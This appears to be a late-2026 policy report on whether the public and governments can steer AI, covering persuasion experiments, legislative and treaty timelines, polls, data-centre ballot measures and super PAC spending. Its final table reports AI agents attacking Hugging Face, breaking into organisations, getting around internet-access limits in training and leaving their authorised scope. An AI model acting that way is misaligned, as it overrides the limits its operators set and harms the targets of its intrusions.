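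But dependence on AI is a strong obstacle to switching it off and a weaker one to halting its development. If a government stopped the training of more powerful models but let people keep using existing ones, the tax office could carry on as before, though investors who had bet on the next generation would lose money. This is why Barnett wants any halt to leave existing models in use.

### Can AI change voters' minds?

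Persuasion could weaken the public's influence without taking away anyone's vote. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared how well AI and skilled human persuaders change people's minds. Their four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the three on political attitudes, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a human or an AI that argued for it, typically for 14 minutes, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. Nobody was told whether they were talking to a human.

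| Persuader | Preparation | Average shift compared with the control group (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Members of the public | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | Seven days' notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | The tournament, plus four days' notice | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | About eight hours of paid research | 8.3 |
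| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | About eight more hours, spent practising against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI | Instructions to argue with information | 13 to 14 |

Most groups of human persuaders were offered prizes of up to £1,000, which gave them good reason to try hard. Even so, none of the 318 individual estimates for human persuaders in the first two experiments was reliably better than the AI's. Of the participants who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group.

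The AI's advantage seems to have come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The more checkable claims a persuader made, the more people changed their minds. Inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell them apart.

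In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and professional fundraisers raised it by 6.6 pence.

Most of the effect on attitudes faded. The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, and 2,782 people rated the proposals again. Among them, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

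None of this measures AI's effect on elections. The researchers did not ask anyone how they would vote, and opinions about parties and candidates may be harder to change than opinions about a single policy. The participants were paid and heard from only one side. A campaign would have to get voters to spend 14 minutes on a chat. If one voter in twenty did so, average agreement with its policy across the electorate would be about 0.6 points higher immediately afterwards and less than 0.1 points higher months later. That might matter in a very close race if the conversations happened just before polling day, but the other side could use AI too. The experiments did not test repeated conversations, which might have larger effects.

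The greatest risk may lie outside elections. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that companies that build persuasive AI could decide which positions it will argue for, even if every campaign had equal access to it. Those companies would have a stake in any debate over regulating AI. Barnett mentions one documented case in which an AI company apparently funded an AI-generated news site to discredit its critics. One case does not show that the tactic works, and the same tools could help small campaign groups that cannot afford professional staff.

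### How much has labour's position changed?

The best-known sign of change concerns young workers. In August 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen published an update to their Stanford study, with a title that begins "No Widespread Displacement". They reported that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. It is disputed how much of this gap is due to AI, because companies also hire fewer beginners when they cut back for ordinary reasons.

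The argument depends on companies and governments being able to do without most of their workers. Even if AI caused the whole gap, the study would not show this, because it covers only one age group in certain occupations. Drago and Laine suggest checking whether the revenue of ordinary states starts to resemble that of rentier states. In 2022, taxes on companies of every kind supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, while Saudi Arabia gets about 75% of its revenue from oil. Another useful measure is labour's share of the US economy, which Kulveit and colleagues put at around 60%, where it has stayed for more than a century.

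These figures suggest that the public still has most of the economic leverage it had before AI, but they may give little warning before that changes. In a simplified projection by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks, because people become more productive at the rest, and then collapse before automation is complete. A trade union that waited for wages to fall before bargaining over automation could find that its members' bargaining power had already peaked.

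## Can laws and international agreements be made in time?

People outside the AI companies influence AI mainly through laws and agreements between states. Among the best-known AI laws, the quickest took effect about a year after it was introduced. Parts of the slowest will have taken more than seven years, which is longer than the time left before several proposed deadlines for controlling AI.

### How long AI laws have taken

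The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act on 21 April 2021. The Act entered into force 39 months later, on 1 August 2024, though hardly any of its rules applied then. Makers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, had duties from August 2025, but the Commission could not fine them until August 2026, 63 months after it proposed the Act. Stricter rules for "high-risk" uses such as hiring were also due in August 2026. In July 2026 the EU postponed them to December 2027 and postponed the rules for AI built into regulated products to August 2028.

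Some of the delay in passing the EU AI Act was useful. The 2021 proposal contained no rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT was released in November 2022, while EU governments and the European Parliament were still working on the text, and they added such rules before reaching a deal in December 2023. A law passed in early 2022 would probably have left out the models that now cause the most concern.

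US states have moved faster. California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, and it took effect a year later. It requires the largest developers to publish their plans for preventing catastrophes and to report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act has similar requirements and takes effect on 1 January 2027, 22 months after legislators introduced it.

These laws passed quickly partly because they require less of companies. Neither requires a company to get permission before it releases a model. California also had a head start because Wiener had introduced a stricter bill, SB 1047, in February 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in September.

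| Measure | Introduced | Takes effect | Months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | January 2026 | 12 |
| The same, starting from SB 1047 | February 2024 | January 2026 | 23 |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | January 2027 | 22 |
| EU AI Act, entry into force | April 2021 | August 2024 | 39 |
| EU AI Act, enforcement over general-purpose models | April 2021 | August 2026 | 63 |
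| EU AI Act, most high-risk uses | April 2021 | December 2027 | 79 |
| EU AI Act, AI in regulated products | April 2021 | August 2028 | 87 |

A voluntary agreement can be much quicker. On 29 September 2026, 17 days after Amodei called for a slower pace, President Trump signed an accord at the White House with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it, so a company that decides its rivals are getting ahead can drop out and risk only its reputation. The accord could still reduce the time a later law would take. If the companies hire auditors now, Congress could require an existing practice instead of designing a new one.

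### A law begun in December 2026

If Congress began a law in December 2026 and took as long as the EU did, the law would enter into force in March 2030, and officials could enforce its rules for general-purpose models from March 2032.

Four dates from the warnings and forecasts can serve as deadlines: early 2027 (VandeHei), mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's April median for an automated coder), about 2032 (METR's model) and 2050 (the median expert's date for AGI in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey). Treating them as deadlines assumes that a law passed after each date would come too late, which the forecasters did not claim.

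Laws can also pass within two weeks. During the 2008 financial crisis, the US Treasury sent Congress a plan to rescue the banks on 20 September. The House of Representatives rejected a version of it on 29 September, but Congress passed another on 3 October and President Bush signed it the same day. The Treasury first put money into banks on 28 October, 38 days after sending the plan. At that pace, a law proposed on 1 December 2026 would be in force by 14 December, and officials would first use it on about 8 January 2027.

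| Pace | Date reached | Early 2027 | Mid-2028 | 2032 | 2050 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2008 bank rescue, first use | January 2027 | Just in time | In time | In time | In time |
| SB 53, taking effect | December 2027 | Too late | In time | In time | In time |
| RAISE Act, taking effect | October 2028 | Too late | Too late | In time | In time |
| EU AI Act, entry into force | March 2030 | Too late | Too late | In time | In time |
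| EU AI Act, enforcement over general-purpose models | March 2032 | Too late | Too late | Too close to call | In time |

Only a law passed as quickly as the 2008 bank rescue could meet VandeHei's deadline, and Congress moved that fast because of the financial crisis. Treasury officials had drafted a rescue plan in April of that year but waited for months because they did not think Congress would approve one before a crisis.

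Passing a law quickly also has drawbacks. In 2008, the US Treasury asked Congress for money to buy bad mortgage assets, then used it to buy shares in banks, which the law was worded broadly enough to allow. An emergency AI law might give one official similarly broad powers, with little time to consider how they could be misused. AI companies might also go to court to fight an order to stop training, whereas the banks wanted the money.

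Fixed dates make the comparison look more certain than it is. With the 10% yearly risk from the earlier illustration, even a law that takes 63 months has about a 58% chance of being in time. Some laws, such as a duty to report incidents, would also still work after a company built an automated coder.

Governments can sometimes act without passing a new law. On 29 October 2026 the New York Times reported that a former executive at a major Nvidia customer was a suspected Chinese intelligence asset with close ties to Nvidia's chief executive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule targeting a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. Officials may have been drafting the rule before the scandal, but they did not have to wait for Congress because the department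 already had power over exports. Chip restrictions can therefore take much less time to introduce than rules that require a government to create a regulator first.

### The opening after the midterms

In *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, the policy analyst Anton Leicht argued in early 2026 that Congress would probably pass no AI law before the November midterms. He thought it might have a short opening to pass one afterward, which would close once the presidential primaries began.

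Leicht expected an opening for AI legislation soon after the new Congress met in January 2027. Before the midterms, he thought, Democrats had reason to wait, because they could expect at least as good a law from the next Congress, with more of the credit, and could meanwhile campaign against the Republicans on AI. That reason would disappear after the elections. He also expected voters to increasingly connect AI with things they already cared about, such as jobs and the power of technology companies, so fewer members of Congress would be content to do nothing.

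He expected it to start closing in late 2027, when presidential candidates begin building national profiles. Primary candidates have to stand out from others in their party, and AI divides both parties. Anyone who wants to campaign on the issue has a reason to block a compromise, because it would calm the dispute.

That leaves roughly ten months, less than SB 53 took. Congress could pass an existing bill in that time, but would struggle to write a complicated one from scratch. Leicht also warned that members who mainly wanted to pass something might pass a bad law, such as a broad ban on state laws in exchange for narrow rules about current harms. He advised safety campaigners to link their proposals to popular causes. A child-safety law, for instance, could require testing chatbots for deception and flattery instead of relying on age checks.

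As he forecast, Congress passed no general AI law before the midterms. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of the past year's main attempts to override state laws was a statute. There are also signs of the appetite he predicted. In November, House members from both parties founded an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which already has more than two dozen members and plans to help write bills and respond quickly to incidents.

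Leicht's prediction about the president is less convincing. He thought Trump would probably sign a bill because vetoing a rare agreement in Congress would hurt Vice President Vance's chances of succeeding him. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, says that AI bills will have to survive a veto. He writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that wants light regulation, so he has reason to stress this obstacle, but a veto would be hard to override. The midterms gave Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. An override takes two-thirds of the votes in each chamber. If every member voted and all the Democrats agreed, they would still need 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Even without a veto, they would need four Republican senators to end debate on most bills.

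Trump has said that he and Xi Jinping both want regulations, according to a Fox News report cited in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. At the Asia-Pacific summit the same week, he said the US opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. These statements are compatible if he wants national rules and no international ones. He has not said which national rules he would sign.

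Congress may not need to wait until January to restrict chip exports. It passes a defence bill every year, and members of both parties are trying to add export controls to this year's. One proposal, the revised AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban selling the most advanced chips to China or giving it remote access to them. House leaders of both parties support adding some chip restrictions. A defence bill is also harder for a president to block than a standalone bill. Trump vetoed one in December 2020, and Congress overrode him nine days later.

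The new Congress could also spend some of its ten months organising itself. In October, Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker, had not ruled out a special panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against it to protect their own jurisdiction.

### The fight over state laws

Most of the AI-specific rules that bind American developers come from the states. If a federal law overrode them before its own rules took effect, the US could temporarily have less AI regulation than it has now.

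In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a 10-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts. That December Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and barring states with "onerous" ones from some federal broadband money. A White House framework followed in March 2026. In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that some state laws conflict with federal rules and are therefore overridden. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state law.

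Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but delayed its main duties until mid-2026. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced the law with one that mostly requires companies to notify people. Butler's group says the change removed important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may not have been the only reason for the change, but Colorado and the EU both changed their rules during the long wait between passing a law and applying it. A long wait delays a law's benefits and gives opponents more chances to weaken it.

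The main federal bill on the subject is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026. It covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. It would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. A bipartisan House proposal reported in June would have overridden state laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*).

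If such a three-year ban began in mid-2027, it would last until mid-2030, two years after Kokotajlo's forecast date for an automated coder. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, calling three years "a lifetime in AI". He wants the federal government to deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines and the states to keep control of matters such as fraud and children's safety. PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* reports that the National Governors Association, which represents governors of both parties, asked Congress for a similar division of responsibility on 22 November.

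Matt Schruers, who heads a trade association of technology companies, replied that companies need one standard they can follow everywhere. His example was laws that require websites to check users' ages but restrict the information they may keep to do so. This is a real problem, probably most of all for small firms. It is a weaker objection to rules for frontier models, because the FRONTIER Act's threshold exempts small developers.

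On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would replace the ban on state rules with a federal minimum standard, overriding weaker state laws but leaving stricter ones in place. According to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues summarise, the new version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. Most of the one-year warnings are based on this development. But Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. A Democratic House could pass such a bill, but she could then lack the Republican votes to get it through the Senate or override a veto.

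Training also keeps becoming more efficient while Congress debates, so increasingly capable models can be trained below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A bill that takes effect in 2028 needs to set a lower threshold or let a regulator change it.

### Bills to ban superintelligence

By September 2026, there were bills to ban superintelligent AI in both the US and the UK (Perrigo, 2026, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the US bill. It would permanently ban superintelligence, create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence and set prison terms of up to 20 years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Courts could also dissolve companies that broke the law, which the bill calls the "corporate death penalty".

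Most laws let companies carry on while officials write the detailed rules. This bill would first pause advanced AI development until the new department had rules and a process for reviewing models. If that took three years, the pause would last three years. Slow rule-making would therefore hold back the companies instead of leaving the public unprotected. Companies would want the rules finished quickly, but anyone who wanted a longer pause would have a reason to delay them.

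*Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (MeriTalk, 2026) reports that a summary of the bill defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. This definition is close to what many people call AGI, which some researchers think already exists. Companies and the government would probably spend years in court over which models the ban covered.

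The bill was unlikely to pass in the Republican Congress. Like the FRONTIER Act, it lapses when that Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so its supporters will have to introduce it again. A Democratic majority makes a hearing more likely, but Trump has resisted much milder rules. For now, the bill may be useful mainly as a finished text. If a disaster changed enough minds, Congress would already have a draft to work from, as the Treasury did in September 2008.

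### How long treaties have taken

A ban in one country leaves developers elsewhere free to continue, so the strictest proposals also need a treaty. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is often cited as a successful treaty. Governments began formal talks on the ozone layer in January 1982 and in 1985 agreed on a convention that set no limits on these chemicals. Talks on limits opened in December 1986. The protocol was signed nine months later and entered into force on 1 January 1989, seven years after the first talks but only 25 months after the talks on limits began.

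The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, is in some ways a useful precedent for an AI treaty. A small number of companies made most of the chemicals it limits, much as one company makes almost all leading AI chips. The protocol restricts trade with countries outside it, which gave them a reason to join. Its members can also tighten limits on chemicals it already covers without ratifying a new treaty, and an AI treaty would need something similar as training became more efficient. But the chemical companies could sell substitutes, and no government expected the old chemicals to give it a military advantage. The damage was also reversible, because the ozone layer can recover once emissions stop, whereas nobody can recall a model's weights after they are published.

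Nuclear arms treaties are a closer comparison for AI agreements, because each side fears the other will cheat. The US and the Soviet Union opened talks on START I, which cut their long-range nuclear weapons, in June 1982. They signed it in July 1991, months before the Soviet Union broke up, and it entered into force in December 1994, more than 12 years after the talks began. Its successor, New START, took under 21 months, from May 2009 to February 2011. The negotiators could build on the earlier treaty's definitions and methods of inspection.

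AI would be harder to inspect than missiles were. Unlike a missile launcher, a cluster of chips can become ten times more powerful when someone finds a better algorithm. Governments also controlled their own missiles, whereas private companies own most of the chips in the US.

Suppose that the US and China began negotiating limits on AI in December 2026.

| Pace | Months | Entry into force |
| --- | --- | --- |
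| New START | 21 | September 2028 |
| Montreal Protocol, from talks on limits | 25 | January 2029 |
| Montreal Protocol, from first talks | 84 | December 2033 |
| START I | 149 | May 2039 |

Even the fastest of these would miss a mid-2028 deadline. Both fast cases also depended on earlier work. The 1985 convention gave the ozone negotiators a framework, and the New START teams could draw on decades of arms control. AI has no such treaty to build on, though experts could develop methods for counting chips and checking data centres before leaders decide to negotiate.

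### Where the US and China stand

The American and Chinese governments are talking about AI, but they have not announced negotiations on limits. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Under Trump, AI became part of the trade talks. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that, according to the Chinese commerce ministry, the first AI dialogue within those talks took place in September 2026.

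Trump and Xi met in Washington later that month. Afterwards, both governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which are almost identical, though the White House uses Trump's term "super intelligence" where Beijing writes "AI". On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

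Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI and that AI should not launch major military actions by itself. This goes further than the 2024 pledge, which covered only nuclear weapons. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi asks for coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough, and on the day of the meeting the two sides had not yet settled how the incident channel would work.

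A channel of this kind is useful and fairly easy to set up, because neither side has to give anything up. The US and the Soviet Union agreed on their hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed START I, which cut their nuclear arsenals, 28 years later. This shows that two rivals can agree on a way to warn each other long before they agree to reduce their weapons.

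The American and Chinese governments both still want to win the AI race, and that is the obstacle to limits. Bessent told CNBC that a technological lead for American laboratories was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. China opposes the chip rule of 16 November, which would make it harder for Chinese companies to catch up. A treaty like the one Scher and colleagues propose would require both countries to give up the race and let each other check that they had. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they also have to settle tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce.

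## Has public pressure changed anything so far?

So far, public pressure has affected where companies build data centres more than what kind of AI they develop. In NBC's exit poll for the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit. But very few American voters choose a candidate because of AI.

### What people want, and how much they care

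Support for AI rules is older than the backlash of 2026. Gold (2025), in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*, cites a Gallup poll in which 80% of US adults thought the government should "maintain rules for AI safety and data security" even if this slowed AI development. This position is easy to agree with because the only drawback given is slower progress, which many people would welcome anyway.

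People who want AI rules do not necessarily trust the government to write them. In Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026), 63% of registered voters lacked confidence that the federal government could regulate AI properly. Newsmax's *Poll* (2026) describes an NBC News survey in which 20% of voters thought Republicans handled AI better and 19% thought Democrats did. Most of the rest thought neither party was doing a good job or the two were about the same.

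Americans also worry more about what AI will do to society than to their own lives. In an October poll reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 73% of Americans saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65% that it would eliminate many jobs, and 33% that it would lead to human extinction, yet half said AI was good for them personally.

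| Poll | Respondents | Question | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fox News, 23–26 January 2026 | 1,005 registered voters | Is the use of AI in the US moving too quickly? | About 60% too quickly, 6% too slowly |
| NBC News, 27 February–3 March 2026 | 1,000 registered voters | Do AI's risks outweigh its benefits? | 57% yes, 34% no |
| ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos, October 2026 | US adults | Is AI good or bad for society? | 57% bad, 42% good |
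| NBC exit poll, November 2026 | Midterm voters | Will AI harm society more than it helps? | About 67% yes |

The ten-point difference between the two NBC figures, taken eight months apart, is weak evidence of a rise because the questions and the respondents were different. The evidence that views on data centres have changed is stronger. PBS's *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms* cites Annenberg polls in which opposition rose from 49% early in 2026 to 61% in the summer. However, FiftyPlusOne's *Americans want AI for work, but oppose data centers near home* compares polls that asked about a data centre "in their area", "in their community" and "within 10 miles of your home", and finds that support was lower when the wording suggested a closer building.

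How much voters care is less clear, because two common ways of asking them get very different answers. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* reports that 56% of voters in the NBC exit poll called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. The Cato Institute (2026) cites an October New York Times/Siena poll in which less than 1% called them the most important issue, and a Gallup poll in which they ranked 10th out of 11 issues, ahead of only climate change.

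Both results can be right, because a voter can call several issues crucial but name only one as the most important, and in 2026 that was usually an issue other than AI. Nearly nine in ten voters called the cost of living a crucial or major factor, according to The Standard's *Top takeaways from the US midterm elections*. The exit poll also asked about AI and data centres together, so the 56% includes people who were angry about their electricity bills but had no opinion on superintelligence.

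In January, Blue Rose Research (2026), a Democratic polling firm, found that AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance to voters, but had risen more than any other over the previous year. Such polling gives members of Congress a good reason to avoid looking friendly to AI companies, but a weaker reason to spend scarce time on an AI bill when voters want lower prices.

### The votes on data centres

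Voters had a direct say only on data centres. Trackers disagree on the number of local measures, with totals from 41 to 47, but agree on the outcome. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) counts 44 approved restrictions, 21 of them in Ohio. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people, where voters rejected compulsory public hearings for large industrial projects.

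Many of the ballot measures on data centres were milder than the bans some headlines reported. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) counts at least six places that voted to ban construction. Two Ohio cities, Urbana and Hubbard, approved outright bans with 76% and 77% of the vote. One Kansas measure imposes a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can lift it. Other measures limited energy use, changed zoning rules or required officials to get voters' approval for a project.

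Across all the measures, 77% of voters chose restriction. Slade, Stockton and colleagues report in *The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson* that the measures drew 265,967 votes in total, well under 1% of the votes cast nationally. The towns were also not typical. Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that citizens, not elected officials, started more than half of the measures, and people seldom campaign for a measure they expect their neighbours to reject. The 77% therefore probably overstates opposition nationally, although national polls also find majorities against new data centres.

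These restrictions have hardly slowed construction so far. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections*, more than 300 local bans across the US have delayed only three developments, with a combined capacity of 2.3 gigawatts. Companies expect to bring 38 gigawatts into operation by 2027.

Companies can also build elsewhere. The Cato Institute cites Google's announcement of a $15 billion expansion in Malaysia. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are looking for small sites of 20 to 30 megawatts, partly because their giant sites face delays. Even a 20-megawatt site could power more than 10,000 H100 chips. If local opposition scatters chips across more sites and countries, governments will find them harder to track, which is the opposite of what Barnett recommends.

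State governments could have a larger effect. Texas has overtaken Virginia in data-centre growth, and its governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, has promised an immediate statewide moratorium on approving and building new data centres. Her predecessor, Greg Abbott, had already paused new connections to the power grid during an energy audit. President Trump, who strongly supports data centres, has got technology companies, governors and utilities to promise that the technology companies will pay for their own power.

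These are real concessions, and some of them came before anyone had voted. But they deal with electricity, water and land, and don't limit which models a company can train.

### Two super PACs and a misleading score

AI companies and investors used super PACs to pay for much of the campaigning over AI policy. Super PACs are political committees that are allowed to spend unlimited sums on elections but not to coordinate with candidates.

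| | Public First | Leading the Future |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aim | Stricter AI rules | Light national rules that override state laws |
| Prominent backers | Anthropic and its co-founder Dario Amodei | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman |
| Spending | Over $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Candidates for Congress who won | 10 of 17 (59%) | 41 of 48 (85%) |
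| Alex Bores's primary | $15 million for him | $8 million against him |

Most of these figures come from NDTV Profit, which published them when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided. They suggest that the group against strict rules did much better, but a win rate is a poor measure of influence if a group mostly backs candidates who would have won anyway.

WIRED found that Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats (cited in Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). To illustrate with invented numbers that fit this reporting, suppose that 40 of the group's 48 candidates were in safe seats, each with a 97% chance of winning, and that the other eight each had a 30% chance. The group could then expect about 41 victories even if its money had no effect.

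Leading the Future did badly in its riskier races. Two super PACs linked to the group spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points. She lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". According to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*, two Republican House candidates who had each received more than $500,000 in support also lost.

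Public First may have won less often because it chose closer races, so its lower win rate doesn't prove that it wasted its money. Measuring either group's influence would require comparing each result with what polls predicted before the group spent money on the race. The general election offers few cases for such a test. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites an Intercept analysis, published days before the election, which found that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

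The primaries were a better test, because fewer people vote in them and many candidates are little known. The most expensive was in New York's 12th congressional district, where Alex Bores, who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act, ran for the Democratic nomination. He lost in June, so Leading the Future could claim to have punished a legislator for regulating AI.

That claim has two weaknesses. Weigel (2025), in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, reported that Bores was not close to being the front-runner when the group chose him as its first target in November 2025, and thought the attack had boosted his campaign. The winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety. The $8 million may have helped defeat one advocate of AI rules, but his loss does not show that the district's voters opposed those rules.

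The victory also hurt Leading the Future. After the primary, Brockman backed out of giving the group another $25 million, amid strong objections from OpenAI's employees. Ron Conway, its only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

*Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) found that both groups' television and digital ads largely avoided AI. A vote cast after seeing an ad about another issue doesn't show what the voter thinks about AI policy.

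Public First's victories are not clear evidence of public pressure either. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reports that half of the $80 million the group's super PAC had raised came from Anthropic. Anthropic says it wants stricter rules for safety's sake, and most voters seem to agree, but it is still paying to influence rules that it and its competitors will have to follow.

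Money spent on safe seats could still buy access to legislators. In Congress it is easier to block a bill than to pass one, so an industry that wants few new rules needs only a few well-placed allies. But donors can't count on support in return. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who later supported state AI rules that its donors oppose.

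### Did AI help the Democrats win?

Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress, and many had campaigned against data centres or technology companies. Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat in Ohio, called his opponent "the face of data centers". *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes the results as a warning to politicians who ally themselves with the AI industry.

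But Democrats did well almost everywhere, including where AI hardly came up. CBS News (2026) called the election a referendum on Trump and found that voters who thought the economy was bad backed Democrats for the House. *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (Boak, Yoo and Lodhi, 2026) also emphasises inflation and reports that more than half of voters called government corruption crucial to their vote.

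A national swing of this kind hides any effect AI may have had. Suppose Democrats gained eight points on average nationally, while Democrats who campaigned against data centres gained nine. If the candidates and their districts were otherwise alike, opposing data centres added about one point. Someone who looked only at those opponents might credit the issue with all nine.

Slade and colleagues, whose outlet campaigns against data centres, count at least 47 winning candidates for Congress who supported a national moratorium, 17 of whom took seats from the other party. Judging whether the moratorium helped them would also require knowing how many of its supporters lost and how similar Democrats who didn't support it did. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most voters who opposed a data centre in their community backed Democrats. But many of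 them would have voted for a Democrat anyway.

The Cato Institute, which favours light regulation, asked whether AI influenced how people voted and answered "maybe". Some of its own figures suggest a larger role, with between 53% and 57% of voters in Ohio, Texas and Mississippi calling AI and data centres a crucial or major factor. Still, its caution is justified. The results show politicians that candidates could oppose the industry and win, but not that opposing it won anyone a seat.

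Even if AI doesn't decide elections, the belief that it does could affect Congress. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members to be "much more frightened of being on the wrong side of voters" than of the industry's money. The election also changed who will write AI bills in Congress. Two of the Public First candidates who won House seats, Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, had already written far-reaching state AI laws.

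### Why the companies paused

OpenAI and Anthropic paused some work in 2026, before anyone voted. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describe the first pauses. The Press Trust of India and Reuters reported the later ones.

| Made public | Company | What it stopped | What had happened before |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18 August | OpenAI | Some training of its latest models, for two weeks | In July its agents had attacked Hugging Face |
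| 31 August | Anthropic | Outside tests of hacking skills, and riskier kinds of training for several weeks | In July it had disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations |
| By 25 September | OpenAI | Most work in which its most capable models use tools | On 20 September an agent in training had got around limits on its internet access |
| 28 September | OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope |

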